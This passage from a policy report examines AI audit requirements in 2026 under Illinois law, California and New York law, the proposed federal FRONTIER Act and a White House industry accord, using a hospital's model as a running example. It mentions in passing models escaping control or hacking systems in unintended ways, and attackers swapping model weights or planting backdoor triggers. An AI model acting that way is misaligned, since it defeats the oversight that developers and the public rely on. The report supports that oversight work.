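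The engrossed bill, the version that the state Senate passed, requires the framework to describe how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The mention of modification is welcome because most developers' public security promises are about theft.

Before using this clause, the auditor has to decide whether it covers the hospital's model. The developer sells access to the model but hasn't published the weights, and the bill doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until the public can download them, but a developer could argue otherwise.

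Next, the auditor goes through the framework and lists the developer's promises about weights. Suppose one promise is that two people approve every change to the stored weights, but three of the 40 changes in the storage log had only one approver. The auditor must judge whether this is a material deviation. If it is, the report must describe it, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

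If the framework promised only "appropriate access controls", almost any controls would satisfy it, and the same three changes might not count as a deviation. The law therefore makes vague promises safer for developers than precise ones. The required assessment of internal controls partly remedies this, because the auditor could criticise weak controls even if they comply with the framework. Publication may also help, since outsiders can compare frameworks, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

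The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to do all the reading on the developer's premises. The bill doesn't mention interviews with staff, which Chiodo considered auditors' main need. An auditor could argue that the duty to assess internal controls implies interviews, since documents rarely show how people get around a control.

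Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe their nature and the reasons for them as far as security allows. State officials can request the report, but their copy may also be redacted. The engrossed text doesn't give the auditor a right to dispute redactions publicly, so METR has a stronger position under its agreement with Anthropic than an Illinois auditor would have by law.

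Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level would cost about $1 million or more, so a first fine might cost a developer no more than the audit it skipped, though the damage to its reputation would probably cost it more.

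The engrossed bill also leaves a gap in what developers must report between audits. It counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the modification results in death or bodily injury. If the developer discovered that someone had replaced the hospital's model, and restored the right one before any patient was harmed, this clause wouldn't require a report. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition and would cover any unauthorised access to the weights. That seems clearly better, because a discovered swap is strong evidence that the pipeline is insecure.

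### California and New York

In 2026 California legislated on AI auditors rather than audits. According to Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the measures, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the American term for private bodies that check AI developers. The group says AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

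California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, still doesn't require an audit. Illinois requires one but keeps no register of who may perform it. The two states' rules could work well together if Illinois developers hired auditors registered in California, but neither law requires them to.

Who has to register will depend on how California defines an audit. METR and Apollo test models and examine safety claims, but they don't always call this auditing. They will have to register if the definition includes their work. If it doesn't, a firm could avoid registering by calling its audits "evaluations".

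New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The act doesn't require an audit. Advocates wanted stronger outside checks than the New York and California laws contain, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which adds that private parties can't sue under the New York, California or Illinois law. If the developer's breach of its published framework harmed the hospital, the hospital would have to sue on other grounds, most likely its contract.

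### Compliance and adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit by separating the question of whether the developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is any good.

Large developers would pay for an annual compliance audit, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so "appropriate access controls" might no longer be enough.

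Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also face ongoing assessment by licensed IVOs, according to BillTrack50, which summarises legislation. To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, metrics and methods, how it would get problems corrected, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The department could grant the licence only if it found the IVO independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.

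The department would also have to revoke an IVO's licence on certain findings, including that a model the IVO had verified was inadequately protected. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, which the developer then failed to make.

This gives verifiers a strong reason to look hard for faults, which a fee from the developer does not. It could also make them recommend too much. An IVO worried about its licence might send the developer 400 recommendations so that anything that later went wrong would be on the list, and the developer would have trouble telling which ones mattered. Regulations on the content of assessments could prevent this, for example by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

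The standard is harder to apply. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can check whether an engineer acting alone can replace a model's weights, but it has no comparable method for estimating the value of medical discoveries the model might contribute to. A developer that expects large benefits from its model could therefore use that expectation to justify weak security.

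CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside verification but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. The most disputed part of the bill is its effect on state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version introduced on 23 July would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, said the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

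On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, so the Illinois audit may well begin before any federal one.

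### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

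The outside assessor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but whoever designed the controls decided what they were intended to do. If the developer's monitoring is meant to detect large outgoing transfers, and does, it meets this standard even though it can't detect a swapped weights file. The accord specifically includes preventing models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, which is understandable after the summer's breaches, but the quoted passages don't mention people tampering with models.

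Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord also doesn't appear to require anyone to publish an assessment, so the hospital might never learn what the assessor found, or even that an assessment took place.

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," so it will be awkward for them to oppose outside assessment in principle when a bill comes up. The reporting line to the board is a good idea because if a manager overrides a security control, the auditor needs someone above that manager to tell.

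### Who may call themselves an auditor

Desai's main criticism of the accord is that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, and independent checks on the quality of their work.

Her firm would benefit from such rules, but her example is a good test of the alternatives. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But a past consulting contract may not count as a financial interest, so a firm that designed the controls last year might be allowed to audit them this year if it listed the conflict in its report. General auditing standards would probably forbid this, and the act requires auditors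 to follow generally accepted standards. However, those standards come from financial auditing, and nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for the safety of AI models. MultiState sees the delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary expertise.

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions. The first is an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified to examine access logs couldn't present itself as an expert in backdoors. The second is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could update them faster than a legislature can. Two of the paper's co-authors work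 for the company behind AIUC-1, which has an interest in how accreditation is designed.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which firms to recognise, so a hospital that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should ask who accredited the certifier. But an auditor who is qualified to judge a management system may not know how to compare a model's activations with and without a suspected trigger.

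Accreditation can also exclude capable evaluators. Much of the best public criticism of AI developers has come from small non-profits such as METR. If accreditation required decades of assurance experience, a large accounting firm would qualify easily and METR might not. Desai writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks, and that neither background automatically qualifies anyone to assess a whole system. Separate endorsements or joint teams would allow for that. Virginia has also ordered a study of how to license IVOs, and its legislators could take up a bill in early 2027.

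### Capture and narrow scope

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, has different objections, summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." A paper she co-wrote warns that companies may capture the system or use it to build "regulatory moats" that keep out competitors. It also points out that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk.

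Her first point applies to most of the table. An Illinois auditor can recommend improvements but can't order them, although the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer broke the law. The accord makes a board committee responsible for fixing problems, and nobody outside the company can compel it to act. Trahan's revision would answer this objection by letting federal officials order corrections. Even without that power, audits could help if customers can read the findings and refuse to buy.

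There is some evidence of regulatory capture. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, says Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and that the industry would resist federal legislation less if it followed those laws. But Illinois added an audit duty that the earlier laws lack, so the companies didn't avoid outside checks by taking part in the negotiations. Their involvement may have influenced details such as who makes the redactions, but that is hard to establish from outside.

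The worry that audit costs will protect large developers from smaller competitors looks weaker for the laws as written. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. The FRONTIER Act could cover a developer with much less revenue, but that developer would have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add about 0.3% to that. Audits could become a real burden if customers started demanding the same ones from small developers that no law covers. Desai also warns that assurance has to remain affordable for smaller companies.

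The complaint about scope matters most to the hospital. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The FRONTIER Act's definition is almost the same. A model that recommended dangerous doses to one patient after another would fall outside both, even if an attacker had planted the fault and it eventually harmed hundreds of people.

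Legislators can reasonably reply that they wanted to deal with the worst outcomes first, and that medical regulators already oversee medical products. Some of the same controls would also protect the hospital, because they stop an engineer from replacing the model's weights, whether to build a weapon or to change a dose. But these laws don't require auditors to ask the model about doses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies make audits a condition of purchase, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. If the hospital wants an audit that covers dosing, it will have to put that in the contract.
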